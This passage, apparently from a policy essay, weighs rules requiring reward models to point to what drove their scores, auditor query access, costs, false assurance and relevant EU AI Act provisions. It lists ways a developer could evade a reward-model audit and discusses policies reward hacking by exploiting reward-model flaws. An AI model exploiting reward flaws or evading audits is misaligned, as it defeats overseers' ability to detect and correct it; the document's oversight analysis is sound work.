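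A laboratory that uses pointers to debug its own reward model is in a cooperative context, where Bordt and colleagues consider such explanations useful. If the laboratory submits the same pointers to a regulator that could fine it, the context becomes adversarial. Attribution methods for reward models have many settings, such as the masking token and the grouping of sentences, so the laboratory could choose the method and settings that make its reward model look best.

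Bordt and colleagues are right that "Why did this response score 2.0?" has no single correct answer, but "How much does the score fall if this paragraph is removed?" does, and an auditor can check it. A rule that fixes the question and the method in advance would take away much of the developer's choice. Bordt and colleagues also expect much of their criticism not to apply to models that are interpretable by design, though they knew of no research testing such models in an adversarial context. Reward models that calculate the score from their marks have some of this advantage.

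Another reply is that people testing the model directly must still choose which of many thousands of responses to examine, and pointers could help them choose. That is a good reason for a laboratory to use pointers internally, but a weaker reason for a regulator to require them, because a developer with something to hide would have an incentive to point elsewhere.

### Letting auditors run their own tests

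This argument implies a rule that auditors must be able to submit text and receive scores. They could then delete passages, swap labels and rewrite responses without relying on the developer's explanations. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search for biases needed only this access.

A developer could undermine the rule in several ways:

- It could supply an earlier version of the reward model, or one of several scorers that together set the reward.
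- It could leave out the instructions that a generative judge receives during training.
- It could limit the number of queries so severely that a search would take months.
- It could watch the auditor's queries and fix only the biases the auditor finds.

The auditor can check that it has the right reward model and the right instructions by requesting a random sample of responses and scores from the training records. If both are right, the model should reproduce the recorded scores, apart from any randomness in a judge's writing. The auditor also needs those records to see which flaws the policy exploited. The access is helping if the auditor finds exploits that the developer missed and can show them in the policy's outputs.

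An access rule also lets developers use a reward model that returns only a number. It would therefore suit a regulator that wants reward hacking found but has no view on whether pointers are the best way to find it.

### Computation, annotation and reviewers' time

The cost of computing pointers varies enormously with the method.

| Work on one response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Estimating each token's contribution with gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
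| Deleting each of 20 sentences in turn | 20 extra scores |
| Exact Shapley values for 20 sentences | More than a million scores |
| Reviewing code without a critique | About 50 minutes of a contractor's time |

If each of the 76,800 responses in one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs had 20 sentences, rescoring the responses with each sentence deleted in turn would take about 1.5 million extra scores. Testing a 1% sample of the responses would take 15,360, about a fifth as many as the run itself needed. Scoring that sample takes little compute with a small scalar reward model and more with a judge that writes a long rationale each time. Tests inside the network, such as Nadaf's activation patching, can take even more compute.

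Reviewers' time is likely to be the larger expense. Reviewing the 768 responses in that sample at 50 minutes each would take 640 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. Simple chat answers would take less time than code, and good pointers might speed up review, though highlights slowed many translators down on technical text. Meridian Labs says a full default Petri audit requires a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", not counting the time people spend checking the citations.

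Annotation can also be expensive, and researchers trained the MetaRM because most of their comparisons had no human critique. But a developer needs such labels only to train a reward model whose pointers match human judgments. Attribution and an access rule don't require them, so the cost of annotation is mainly an objection to rules that demand accurate locations or good written reasons.

### Accuracy, missing locations and false assurance

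Another objection is that a reward model might score less accurately if it also has to explain its scores. The results so far don't support this as a general claim. Judges trained on reasons as well as verdicts became more accurate, though their training didn't test whether the reasons were faithful, and SARM did better than a larger conventional model. A developer worried about accuracy can compute attributions for a reward model that is already trained, which leaves its scores unchanged. Some designs also have practical drawbacks that accuracy figures don't show, such as GPRM's need for a finished solution.

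The objection that some judgments have no location is stronger, because a rule that always requires a passage will produce false marks in those cases. The rule could allow a reward model to mark the prompt, mark several passages together, or report that the cause is the whole response or something missing from it. A developer could then use "the whole response" to avoid a useful answer, but an auditor can test that claim too. For example, if a reward model attributes a score to length, adding harmless text should change the score, while replacing a passage with another of the same length should not.

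The hardest objection to answer is that a requirement could create false assurance. Raters in the Google DeepMind study over-relied on the assistant despite warnings, and a certificate that the pointers had passed a test could make people trust them even more. Bordt and colleagues similarly worry that an explanation may persuade people that a decision is objective or justified when it isn't.

The risk that reviewers will defer to the reward model also conflicts with efficient sampling, because deference would do the most damage on the highest-scoring outputs. Developers could withhold the score until the reviewer has made a judgment. They could also publish how often the pointers fail and which kinds of exploit they miss, instead of only reporting a pass. There is little direct evidence yet for either measure.

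### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on transparency, human oversight and explanation, but none requires a localized judgment. The relevant articles cover "high-risk" systems, such as some used in education and employment. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe a system's technical capabilities for explaining its output "where applicable", which suggests that not every system needs such capabilities.

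Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A pointer could help an organization meet any of these duties, but so could other kinds of information.

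These articles almost certainly don't apply to a reward model that a company uses only in training, because scoring a chatbot's practice answers is not a decision about a person and doesn't resemble the uses on the high-risk list. The same model could be covered if a school used it to grade students or an employer used it to rank applicants.

It is less clear whether a training-only reward model falls under the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes an exemption for research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market. But Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, argues that the Act can cover systems a company uses only internally, partly because the legal definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. Pistillo treats the question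 as open and considers development work before internal deployment arguably outside the Act. A reward model is hard to classify because the company has finished building it and uses it every day, but only to develop something else.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended Article 113, Articles 13 and 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety laws. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, which was postponed, so people may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

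The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come closer to covering reward models. Annex XI requires providers to document their training methods and what the model "is designed to optimise for". Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. Thorough documentation would probably describe the reward model. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, providers can be fined for giving the regulator incomplete or misleading information.

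EU law also contains an access rule, Article 92, which lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks or when the information it has requested is insufficient. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, source code and everything the provider's employees can use. Providers may not impose constraints that materially impede an evaluation, and the Commission can make them turn off logging that would record its tests. These provisions would block some of the ways a provider could evade an audit of its reward model. However, they cover "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and don't mention reward models, so the Commission might have to argue that a reward model is one of the elements it needs to evaluate the policy model.

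Some other rules explicitly address companies' internal use of models. As Pistillo notes, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report how a model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which would include using it as a judge. Neither provision requires the judge to identify what led to its scores. Laboratories may have unpublished rules of their own. Petri, an auditing tool, provides justifications with citations, but this doesn't require reward models to localize their judgments during training.
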